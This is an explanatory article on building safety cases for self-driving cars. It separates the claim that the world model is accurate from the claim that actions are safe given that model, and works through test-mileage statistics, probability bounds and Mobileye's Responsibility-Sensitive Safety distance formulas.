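# Splitting the safety case for a self-driving car: an accurate world model, and actions that are safe given that model

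## The two claims in a self-driving car's safety case

Before a self-driving car carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, its developer needs a convincing reason to believe that it is safe. Many self-driving systems first use sensor data to build a description of the car's surroundings, then use that description to choose how to steer, accelerate and brake. The developer can therefore argue separately that the description is accurate enough and that the actions are safe if the description is right.

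### One moment of driving

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 miles per hour on a city street when a pedestrian steps off the curb 40 meters ahead. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) all record parts of the scene, but only as pixels and echoes. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes a typical way of turning camera data into objects. An object detector, usually a neural network trained on a very large number of labeled images, marks part of the picture as a pedestrian. In parallel, a localizer works out where the car is. A tracker links the pedestrian to detections in earlier frames and predicts her path, and a fusion engine puts all of this into one set of coordinates.

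The result is the world model, the vehicle's internal description of its current surroundings. It amounts to an annotated map showing the road layout, traffic signals, signs and fixed objects such as mailboxes. It usually includes a list of nearby road users, with the location, size, velocity, type and inferred intent of each. It may also include an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into squares and gives the probability that each one is occupied.

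The steps so far make up perception, which builds and updates the world model. The planner uses that model to select the car's next action. If the model lists a pedestrian close ahead and moving into the lane, the planner selects hard braking, and a controller turns that choice into brake pressure. The cycle then repeats with new data.

This car could hit the pedestrian in two different ways. The detector might miss her, so that the world model shows an open lane and the planner keeps its speed, which would be right if the lane were open. Or the model might have her position and speed right, and the planner might still choose to squeeze past in front of her. The brakes could also fail, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, leave that last stage aside because control theory already covers most of it, and the two-part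 argument does the same.

### What a safety case has to contain

Engineers who build aircraft controls or nuclear shutdown systems set out their reasons for confidence in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when it concerns safety. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state properties of the system or its environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects them in steps, each establishing a parent claim from subclaims or evidence, up to the top claim. Because the steps are laid out, a skeptical reader can look for the one that fails. For a car, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on a given set of roads, and a test report on pedestrian detection would sit several levels down.

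Both claims are relative to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its developers designed it. A world model can be accurate enough for a dry freeway at noon but far too inaccurate in snow. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British Standards Institution, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among the possible conditions. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples: a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and a vehicle that stays inside a mapped area, in daylight, at 25 miles per hour or less. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer should show that the vehicle drives safely inside these conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for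 instance by handing control to a human. A developer who cannot show enough may have to narrow the domain.

### Why test driving cannot carry the case alone

Instead of arguing that a car is safe, a developer could drive it a long way and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, calculates how many miles this would take. If a car fails with probability F on each mile, it completes n miles without failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is no higher than F, a tester therefore needs n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) miles without a failure. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death.

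That case is the easiest because it assumes a perfect record. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for this question and two harder ones. Distances are in miles, and the times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
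|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, given a perfect record (95% confidence) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

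To measure the death rate to within 20%, as in the second row, the test program would have to kill about 96 people, because that precision requires about 96 events. The right-hand columns require far fewer miles, so driving records can provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes. Fleets have also grown well past 100 cars, but even 2,000 cars would need about 26 years of nonstop driving to cover the 11 billion miles, and a developer wants the answer before release.

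Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, reach the same conclusion with a short lemma. Let p be the probability of an accident in one hour of driving, with p below 0.1, and suppose a tester drives 1/p independent hours. The chance of seeing no accident is (1 − p)^(1/p). Since 1 − x is at least e⁻²ˣ for x in this range, that chance is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%. For small p the true value is higher, close to e⁻¹, or about 37%. A car that averages one fatal accident per million hours therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a million-hour test without one, and the result would then look the same as that of a car that never crashes. Driving three times as long cuts the chance to e⁻³, roughly 5%, which is the basis for Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles at 95% confidence.

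Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving, which at 30 miles per hour means 30 million miles of testing. (The RAND figures imply a rate about a third of that, but the method is impractical at either rate.) They then argue that society will want machines a thousand times safer than people, which raises the requirement to 30 billion miles. The factor of a thousand is a judgment about public tolerance. Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a 2020 article by its chief executive Amnon Shashua, supports it by estimating how often a large fleet would injure people. Human drivers have an accident with injuries about once in 50,000 hours, assuming, as Shashua does, an average speed of 10 miles per hour. A hundred thousand robot shuttles, each driving five hours a day, cover 500,000 hours daily. If they were ten times safer than human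 drivers, the fleet would have an accident with injuries about once a day, and if they were a thousand times safer, about once a quarter.

Even 30 billion miles of driving would be evidence only about the software that drove them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if one line of the planner's code changes, the tester can't know whether the change introduced a new failure, so the mileage count has to start again. They also reject simulation as a complete answer for planners, because a simulator that predicts one planner's accident rate almost perfectly may still be wrong about the next. The new planner might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers may not be programmed to react that way.

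Testing alone could not certify an airliner either, because the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a tester knows nothing else about a system, n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n hours without one. But aircraft engineers understand how the system works, have analyzed its hazards, and have good reason to think it contains no serious fault. Given that prior confidence, n hours without failure can support a prediction of roughly 10n more, and experience in service can extend the prediction year by year.

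Engineers cannot understand a large part of a self-driving car in this way. Training a neural network sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why the network will recognize the next pedestrian. This difficulty makes it attractive to divide the argument.

### The 2020 statement of the split

Jha, Rushby and Shankar, computer scientists at the research institute SRI International, divide assurance into showing that the model accurately represents the changing world and showing that the actions are safe and effective given the model. Either the software that builds the model or the software that chooses the actions may use machine learning, so the division does not simply separate learned software from conventional software.

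Jha and colleagues divide the safety case between the world model and the actions because checking a plan is a narrower job than producing one. Finding a good path through a busy junction may well need machine learning. To check a proposed path, a program can compare the car's planned positions over the next few seconds with the positions and speeds of other road users in the world model, and test whether any movement they might make would lead to a collision for which the car is responsible. Engineers can write such a checker as ordinary software and assure it by ordinary methods. Jha and colleagues cite Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and responses, as a standard the checker could apply. If the checker overrides every unsafe plan, the safety argument no longer depends on how the planner works.

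The checker, however, needs a world model too. If the pedestrian is missing from it, the checker will approve the plan that hits her. Bloomfield and Rushby say that safety checks against a faulty model do no good. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on architectures for automated driving from outside both SRI and Mobileye, likewise observes that a certifiably safe trajectory is safe only with respect to the objects the car has observed and the motions it has predicted. So the second claim is fairly tractable, but it is conditional on the first. This is why Jha and colleagues make the model "the central focus for assurance."

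They also doubt that the first claim, that the world model is accurate, can be established easily. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a classifier change its answer. They take this as a sign that correct classifications are fragile in general, and that changing a few pixels might be enough to make one wrong. They think more training will not bring the failure rate down to what a safety-critical system needs, so the surrounding architecture has to catch the errors. This is a strong prediction about a technology that has moved quickly since 2020, and the paper, which they call purely conceptual, has no experiment to support it. But the argument for separating the two claims requires only that checking actions is easier than assuring perception, so it can hold even if the prediction is wrong.

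It also needs a world model that the checker can read. A program can't apply a rule such as "don't hit a pedestrian" if its only description of the street is a list of unlabeled numbers inside a network. Not every current design provides a readable model. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) describes developers as choosing between modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning (from sensor data straight to driving) and a structured middle path.

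### Mobileye's reasons for the same division

Mobileye had reached much the same position in 2017, starting from the question of what counts as an error. The following is Mobileye's account of its own method, and as a supplier it has a commercial interest in both its perception products and the acceptance of RSS.

Mobileye argues that perception has a ground truth but driving policy, its term for the planner's behavior, does not. Two people asked whether there is a car ahead will give the same answer, so engineers can count perception mistakes, estimate the mean time between failures, and try to lengthen it. Two people asked whether the car should yield at an intersection or take its right of way may disagree, because one thinks yielding is safer and the other worries about blocking traffic. Fewer perception mistakes always make a better car, but a safer policy is not always better. On a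 residential street lined with parked cars, a child on an electric bike could shoot out at any moment, and only a car that crawls is sure to stop in time. No human drives like that, because society accepts some risk so that people can get around.

Mobileye concludes that someone has to set rules for what counts as a policy error, and it wants regulators to set the boundary of reasonable risk, as they already do in part with speed limits. Once the rules exist, the policy's target is to cause zero accidents, while perception has a finite target for its failure rate. The zero is partly a matter of definition, because a collision does not count against the policy if the car was obeying the rules and perceiving its surroundings correctly.

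There is a more practical reason in the 2017 paper, and it seems to me the stronger one.

Engineers can test perception software offline, and retest it after each change, by running it on recorded drives with known ground truth, because the camera footage hardly depends on what the software under test would have done. They cannot test a planner this way, because the recording shows only how other drivers actually behaved, and they would have behaved differently if the car had, for example, braked earlier. Each change to the planner would therefore require new driving, unless a proof from rules replaces the statistical evidence.

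The SRI and Mobileye versions divide the safety case slightly differently. Jha and colleagues include the inferred intent of other road users in the world model, so a wrong guess about what a cyclist will do is an error in the model. Mobileye assigns "what would happen next" to driving policy, and then tries to avoid guessing by assuming the worst behavior that is reasonable under the rules. The claim of an accurate model is easier to test when it covers only the present, because a recording can show where the cyclist was, but there was no fact at that moment about where she would be three seconds later.

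Mobileye still separates the two claims but has changed what it requires for each. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that the company develops independently. However, Mobileye no longer considers a low average failure rate sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires eliminating unreasonable risk, partly because human crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcycle rider lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic. This scene is so rare that a system could fail every time it occurs and still have an acceptable mean time between failures.

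## When an accurate model and safe actions add up to a safe vehicle

A car can still hit someone even if its world model is nearly accurate and its planner obeys every rule. The model's error may be small but affect something critical to safety, or the model may be half a second out of date. To conclude that the vehicle is safe, the developer needs to specify exactly what the model must get right and list everything else the conclusion depends on.

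### The condition on the model

Jha and colleagues define the accuracy they need by its effect on actions. Let W be the real world at some moment and M the car's model of it. The model is *safely approximate* if the following holds for every action a:

> if a is safe in M, then a is safe in W.

An action is "safe" if it will not make the car cause a crash. An "action" is best treated as a short plan that ends with the car out of danger, such as "continue for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop in this lane unless a newer plan arrives." A single command to the brakes or the steering is not enough because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a choice that looks good now may lead to an accident five seconds later.

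Suppose that M is safely approximate and that a checker has shown the chosen plan to be safe in M. Any action that is safe in M is then also safe in W, so the plan is safe in W. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to write assurance cases, treats this kind of deductively valid proof as the ideal that a case's informal argument approximates.

An action that is safe in the world does not also have to look safe in the model. If many safe actions look unsafe in the model, the car only loses options, such as a gap in traffic that it could have taken. This delays the passengers but usually hurts nobody, so a developer can make the model cautious, for instance by representing every parked car as half a meter wider than it is.

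This makes the condition quite different from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a car is moving at 15 meters per second (34 miles per hour) toward a stationary van 25 meters ahead. Braking at 5 m/s², it stops in 22.5 meters. If it waits a third of a second before braking, it needs 27.5 meters and hits the van. A model that puts the van at 30 meters makes waiting look safe, so it is not safely approximate. A model that puts the van at 20 meters makes waiting look unsafe, so the car brakes immediately, slightly harder than it needs to, and stops 5 meters short of the van. Both models are wrong by 5 meters, so a test that scored only the size of the error would rate them equally.

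Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a sideways error. A car traveling at 30 meters per second approaches a stopped vehicle 150 meters away. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately if the vehicle is in its lane and it can't change lanes in time, but not if the vehicle is on the roadside. The two positions are 5 meters apart, which is less than 3.5% of the distance. They treat 10% as a realistic accuracy at that range, so an error well within that tolerance can lead the car to make the wrong decision.

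The condition has to cover every action because the planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best score. A plan that wrongly looks safe will often score well, since a route through a gap in traffic that doesn't exist may look like the quickest. A model that is wrong about one plan in a thousand can therefore mislead the planner much more often than that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, warn that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They are writing about learned models that predict the consequences of each action, but a model that only describes the present creates the same problem if it shows a gap that isn't there.

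A weaker condition would be enough for any one trip, because the model only has to be right about the plans the planner chose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define accuracy in roughly this way when they discuss ride comfort. They accept a model if, in all but a small fraction δ of cases, the action chosen from it scores within a margin ε of the best available action when the planner's scoring function is applied to the true situation. Perception can meet this condition more easily, but the definition includes the scoring function, so a developer who changes the planner has to evaluate perception again. Requiring safety for every action avoids this dependence and lets two teams work separately.

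### Premises that the two claims leave out

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems that contain machine learning. When an argument splits a claim into parts, they ask for a side claim that justifies the split, though they say they often omit it from outlines for brevity. They treat any claim asserted without justification as an assumption. For the car, the side claim involves at least four assumptions.

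The world model has to be recent. At 30 miles per hour a car travels about 13.4 meters a second, so a model that is 0.3 seconds old misplaces every stationary object by about 4 meters relative to the car. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden behind something else, predicts a clear path and takes it. By the time it could correct the mistake, the delay in executing commands leaves it too little room to stop. A checker can allow for a response time, but then the developer has to show that the real delay, from the camera's exposure until the brakes take hold, stays below that figure.

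The car also has to brake and steer as the plan assumes. From 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 11 meters, while one that brakes at only 5 m/s² on a wet road needs 18. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, separates descriptive models, which describe how the world is, from prescriptive models, which specify how a system should be. The planner's assumptions about the car's brakes come from the designers' prescriptive model, and an engineer may use such a model in a safety check only after verifying that the real system matches it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise note that a car with a provably safe policy could still cause an accident if a tire burst, all the sensors failed or the software had a serious bug.

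Perception and the planner must use the same definitions for the data they exchange. Suppose perception reports the distance to the center of each vehicle, but the planner interprets it as the distance to the rear bumper. For a car 5 meters long, the planner then overestimates the gap by 2.5 meters. Each component meets its own specification, so testing either one alone would not reveal the error. An empty square in an occupancy grid can be misinterpreted too, because it could mean either that the sensors confirmed the space was free or only that they detected nothing there.

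The car also has to be inside its operational design domain, because the developer gathered the evidence for both claims there. Jha and colleagues suggest that a separate monitor with its own sensors could check this. But the monitor needs evidence of its own, because if it fails to detect a change from rain to snow that puts the car outside the domain, the developer's evidence no longer supports either claim and there is no warning.

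### Adding up the chances of failure

No developer can show that any of this holds with certainty. The argument does, however, turn easily into a statement about probabilities. Consider one hour of driving. If the model is safely approximate throughout, every chosen action is safe in the model and all the remaining premises hold, then the vehicle causes no crash. So if it does cause a crash, at least one of these conditions must have failed. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, which gives:

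> P(crash caused by the vehicle) ≤ P(model not safely approximate) + P(action unsafe in the model) + P(a remaining premise fails)

The bound does not require the failures to be independent. Suppose the three terms are 3, 1 and 2 in ten million, which sum to 6 in ten million. Fog might blind the cameras and also mean wet roads and weak braking, so the failures tend to occur in the same hours. The chance that something fails ranges from 3 in ten million, if the rarer failures happen only in hours when the most common one does, to 6 in ten million, if the failures never coincide. The sum is therefore either right or too high. Multiplying the three numbers would be a serious mistake, because that would give the chance of all three failures happening together (if they were independent), and one failure is enough for a crash.

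Within perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise add the chance of missing a danger to the chance of reporting one that isn't there. They need to assume independence only for a different step, in which several sensing systems vote.

The sum can be far above the real crash rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper on how perception errors lead to vehicle failures, notes, citing earlier work, that not every perception error ends in a collision. If the model shows a false gap in the left lane while the car stays in the right lane, the model is not safely approximate and the bound counts a failure, even though no collision occurs. A developer who can't get the sum below the target therefore can't use this argument to prove the car safe, but the car isn't necessarily dangerous.

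The last term is the hardest to estimate, because it covers whatever the developer may have overlooked. *Assurance 2.0* recommends recording doubts and missing assumptions explicitly and including the sum of their significance in the confidence calculation. It is uncertain whether such a sum can be a real probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably give an absolute figure for confidence in a safety case. Even without a trustworthy number for every term, the inequality is useful because it shows that each term must be below the overall target, so excellent perception can't make up for brakes that fail too often.

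### What the model has to contain

Under the safely approximate condition, the model must also include anything that could change whether an action is safe. This can be more than the car needs to drive well on most days. Wang and colleagues observe that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the system must know to choose between safe actions. For example, a delivery robot that learned only what helps it arrive on time might not distinguish a plastic bag from a small dog.

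The object list, the occupancy grid and the lane map each make up for weaknesses in the others. The list can hold speeds and types, but only for things the detector recognizes. The grid can mark a square as occupied even when the object in it hasn't been identified, which matters for obstacles such as a mattress fallen from a truck, an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The lane map shows whether the stopped vehicle 150 meters ahead is in the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want the model to include right-of-way rules, traffic cones, temporary signs, police activity and anything that blocks the view, such as a fence beside a merging road.

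The model should include the fence because it may hide a road user. Even a model that lists every visible road user perfectly can make it look safe to pull out in front of a hidden one. Jha and colleagues would add a possible vehicle, with low probability, to the part of the grid behind a truck. When the truck moves, the sensors confirm or remove the entry, and until then the car has committed only to actions that are safe in both cases. Similarly, if a truck blocks another driver's view of the car, they would have the model show more uncertainty about how that driver will move.

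A planner can't assume the worst about every hidden place and still drive normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car joining a main road from behind a building. However slowly it creeps forward, a hidden car could arrive fast enough to make the merge dangerous, so a planner that assumed the worst would never merge. On a highway at 30 meters per second, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 meters to stop, so it would have to stay at least that far back to guard against a stationary vehicle hidden by the car in front. Ordinary drivers often follow more closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore limit what a driver must expect, for example by setting a maximum speed for the hidden car. With these limits, the model is safely approximate only if the hidden road users are also within them. If a car comes around the building at twice the assumed speed, the plan was reasonable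 but the model made an unsafe action look safe.

All these entries are in terms that a person can read, which a monitor needs to apply its rules. Jha and colleagues say that without a monitor, the model could consist of variables that a neural network learned on its own. Readable terms don't prevent errors, but they help a tester find them, for example by comparing the pedestrian's position in M with her true one. Wang and colleagues say that many learned models have compact internal states, in which information about a hazard may be compressed, merged with something else or hard to audit. They add that explicit maps of objects and space may lack rare or hidden objects.

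### When added caution causes a crash

Jha and colleagues make a stronger claim about the possible road users they add to the model. Each one reduces the planner's options, so they argue that even faulty reasoning in adding them "cannot make the world model less safe." In a 2022 talk on the same work, Rushby described such changes as making the model more approximate and "therefore safer."

The claim is correct under the definition. If every action on the model's list of safe actions really is safe, removing some of them can't add a dangerous one, but the car still has to take some action.

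Suppose a self-driving car is traveling at 30 meters per second on a freeway. Another car follows 20 meters behind, a motorcyclist is riding alongside in the left lane, and there is a barrier on the right. The self-driving car's perception system falsely detects a pedestrian standing 60 meters ahead. To stop in that distance, the car has to brake at 7.5 m/s². If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide about three seconds after the first one starts braking, with the rear car moving 7.5 meters per second (17 miles per hour) faster.

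| Action | In the world | In the model without the phantom pedestrian | In the model with the phantom pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Slow down gently | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Brake hard | Unsafe (car behind) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Swerve left | Unsafe (motorcyclist) | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The model with the phantom pedestrian is still safely approximate. No action is safe in that model, so no unsafe action is wrongly classed as safe. But a planner that ranks hitting a pedestrian as the worst outcome will brake hard or swerve to avoid the phantom, endangering a real person.

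The result is worse if the checker's rules permit hard braking for any obstacle and leave it to the driver behind to keep enough distance. The phantom pedestrian then adds hard braking, which would otherwise be forbidden, to the list of safe actions, so the original argument no longer applies. If the top claim covers only crashes that the vehicle causes, it may exclude this crash because the driver behind was following too closely, but the crash is just as harmful.

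Other authors recognize the danger, including one of the three who made the claim. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count a phantom object as a safety error, not just a nuisance, when it makes a fast car brake hard with another close behind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, write that a simple emergency brake can trigger unnecessarily and may itself be hazardous, for example by causing a rear-end collision. They were discussing crude guards, however, while the entries in the 2020 paper are low-probability additions that a planner can allow for early by slowing slightly. A narrower version of the claim still holds, that extra caution does no harm as long as it leaves the car at least one action that is safe in both the model and the world. Low speed helps meet this condition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that in heavy fog the affected sensors will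 already have made the car drive slowly, so a needless emergency stop is not dangerous.

Phantom objects need their own error budget, because a crash they cause can look like the planner's fault. In the freeway example, perception made the mistake, but in the inequality the crash falls under "action unsafe in the model." A developer who tests perception only for missed objects would find nothing wrong with it, and might then spend months looking for a fault in the planner.

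### Who predicts what other people will do

In the freeway example, the perception system reported an object that didn't exist. More often the objects are real, and the uncertainty is about where they will go. For example, a cyclist riding along the edge of the road may turn left across the car's path. The developer can make prediction part of the world model or leave it to the planner, and that choice changes what the developer has to show for both claims.

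| | Prediction belongs to the world model | Prediction belongs to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the model | The cyclist's position and speed are right, and so is her path over the next three seconds | The cyclist's position and speed are right |
| Claim about the actions | The plan avoids the predicted path | The plan avoids every path that the rules treat as reasonable |
| She makes an ordinary left turn that the car did not allow for | The model was wrong | The planner was wrong |
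| She does something that the rules treat as unreasonable | The model was wrong | An assumption about behavior was wrong |

Putting prediction in the model makes actions easy to check, since the checker only has to compare two paths. But the claim that the model is accurate becomes very hard to support, because nobody can guarantee what a cyclist will do. If the planner instead has to allow for the cyclist's possible movements, the claim that the actions are safe has to cover a set of futures, and a set large enough to be safe may leave the car unable to move through traffic. RSS, Mobileye's set of safety rules, faces this problem because it assumes the worst case, though only within the range of reasonable behavior.

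Jha and colleagues combine the two approaches, since they put inferred intent in the model but also want the checking software to consider all possibilities. A developer could instead divide the safety case inside the world model, between the part that describes the current state and the part that describes how things move. The developer could test the first part against recordings, but the second would be more like a theory, so the developer would have to state how wrong it might be. Perception and prediction could also give the planner their uncertainty as well as their best guess. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of planning with fallback options, calls for explicit treatment of uncertainty from both. If the planner receives several possible paths for the cyclist, the claim about the model is that her actual path is close to one of them.

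With the learned models that Wang and colleagues survey, even more of the safety case depends on the model's accuracy. These models predict what will happen next for each action the car might take, including how other people would react. The claim about the model must therefore cover how the cyclist would respond both if the car pulled out in front of her and if it waited, although at most one of these will happen. The planner has little left to do except compare the predicted outcomes.

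Any of these divisions can support a safety case if both teams use the same one. If both claims cover prediction, the developer does some work twice. If the perception team claims only that the model describes the present correctly, and the planning team assumes the predicted paths are right, both claims can be true even though nobody has argued that the predictions are accurate.

### How the planner changes what perception sees

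Even with a clear division of responsibility, the two claims are not fully separate, because the car's actions determine where it will be next and what its sensors can detect. If the planner keeps the car close behind trucks, the sensors' view will be blocked more of the time.

The first term of the inequality, the chance that the model is not safely approximate, depends on the planner. The safely approximate condition covers every action at a given moment, but the planner affects how often difficult moments arise. Suppose that perception makes a dangerous error in one scene in 10,000 when a truck blocks the view and in one in a million otherwise. With a planner that spends 1% of its time close behind trucks, the overall rate is about 2 errors per million scenes. With a new planner that spends 5% of its time there, the rate rises to about 6 per million, even though the perception software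 is the same. The developer therefore has to estimate the first term for the planner that will actually drive.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge in theory that the driving policy affects which situations arise, since they define each policy as producing its own probabilities over sequences of situations and actions. But their recordings for testing perception come from many human drivers. They argue that any reasonable policy has only a minor effect on the distribution of scenes, and that simple changes to the data can correct for it. They offer no measurements to support this. Their argument is plausible for a planner that drives much as people do, but less so for one that has learned an unusual style.

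The effect can be much larger when the model itself is learned from driving experience. *SAFER* (2026) tests a planner of this kind in a driving simulator and concludes that a world model is reliable only within the coverage of its training data. A planner that stays within this coverage can hardly improve on the data, while one that explores beyond it acts on the model's errors. Extending the coverage mostly requires experience of failure, so the method lets partly trained agents fail in simulation and then keeps correcting the model on the planner's own driving. The developer therefore can't measure the model's error rate once and keep using that figure in the safety case. The developer can instead record perception errors separately for each type of scene, such as following a truck or turning at a blind corner, and recalculate the total whenever a new planner changes how often the car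 meets each type.

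## Checking that actions are safe, given the model

Suppose the world model is right that the car ahead is 40 meters away and traveling at 20 meters per second (45 miles per hour), and the planner proposes to keep following at the same speed. Whether that is safe depends on how hard the driver ahead might brake in the next few seconds, which even a perfect model of the present can't predict. To check the plan, an engineer has to assume limits on what other people will do, then prove that the car stays safe as long as they stay within those limits.

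Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) checks that actions are safe, given the world model, for cars, pedestrians and junctions. Outside researchers have since confirmed part of its proof by computer and found collisions that its main formula misses.

### What RSS counts as safe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin by ruling out a stronger goal. A car in the middle lane of a busy freeway, with other vehicles on all sides, has no action that guarantees nobody will hit it. It could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. The idea comes from tort law, where the duty of care obliges people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express it in five rules:

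1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if the other driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

A computer can't check a word like "recklessly," so the paper turns each rule into distances, speeds and accelerations.

### The gap behind another car

For the first rule, imagine the worst that can reasonably happen. The front car brakes as hard as anyone should expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond and is still speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes, but only as hard as it can be sure of braking. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

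> d = [ vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B) ]₊

where

- d is the gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v and w are the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time
- b is the least that the rear car brakes afterward
- B is the most that the front car brakes
- [x]₊ means x if x is positive, and zero otherwise.

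The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which reduces the gap needed because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The required gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 meters. The rear car covers that distance in about two seconds, which is the gap many drivers are taught to keep. The table changes one assumption at a time.

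| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The required gap here depends most on the rear car's own braking. If its guaranteed braking falls by 1 m/s², it needs another 18 meters. Much of the original gap is needed because the formula assumes that the rear car brakes weakly while the front car brakes hard. If both cars were certain to brake at 8 m/s², 12.8 meters would be enough.

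### The proper response, and why it works

When the gap becomes smaller than d, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response." For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car driving this way in a single lane never hits the car in front. Before it sets off, it has hit nobody, and it sets off only when the gap is safe. While the gap stays safe there can be no collision, because two cars have to get too close before they can touch. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car immediately starts the proper response, and d is by definition large enough for it to carry out that response to a full stop without contact. The response ends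 either with a safe gap or with the car stationary, waiting for one. The argument already covers both situations, so it applies again to each later stretch of the trip.

The proof assumes that the driver in front brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. It also makes the important assumption that b is smaller than B.

The car computes its proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and follows the strictest limit. This is fast, but it works only because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time, and the proof would have to cover all the vehicles together.

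### Cutting in, crossing paths and hidden traffic

RSS applies the same reasoning sideways. It measures each car's position relative to its lane, so following a bend doesn't count as moving sideways. Take two neighboring cars with sideways speeds u₁ (left car) and u₂ (right car), both positive toward the right. In the worst case, they accelerate toward each other during the response time and then brake their sideways motion. The smallest safe gap between their sides is

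> e = μ + [ ½(u₁ + u₁′)ρ + u₁′²/(2β) − ½(u₂ + u₂′)ρ + u₂′²/(2β) ]₊

Here α is the maximum sideways acceleration of either car, and β is the minimum sideways braking. The speeds at the end of the response time are u₁′ = u₁ + αρ and u₂′ = u₂ − αρ. The margin μ allows for the small wobbles every car makes while driving straight. For example, if ρ = 0.5 s, α = 0.2 m/s², β = 0.8 m/s² and μ = 0.1 m, two cars holding their lanes need 16 centimeters between them. If the right-hand car is drifting left at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 meters.

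Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both gaps are too small. The proper response depends on which gap became too small last. If the cars were already side by side, the sideways gap became too small last, so any sideways movement toward the other car must stop. A driver who recklessly cuts in must therefore stop drifting, while the car holding its lane already complies. If she keeps drifting, the fifth rule applies. The other car predicts that she will continue her present movement, and it must brake or move aside if it can do so without breaking the rules toward anyone else.

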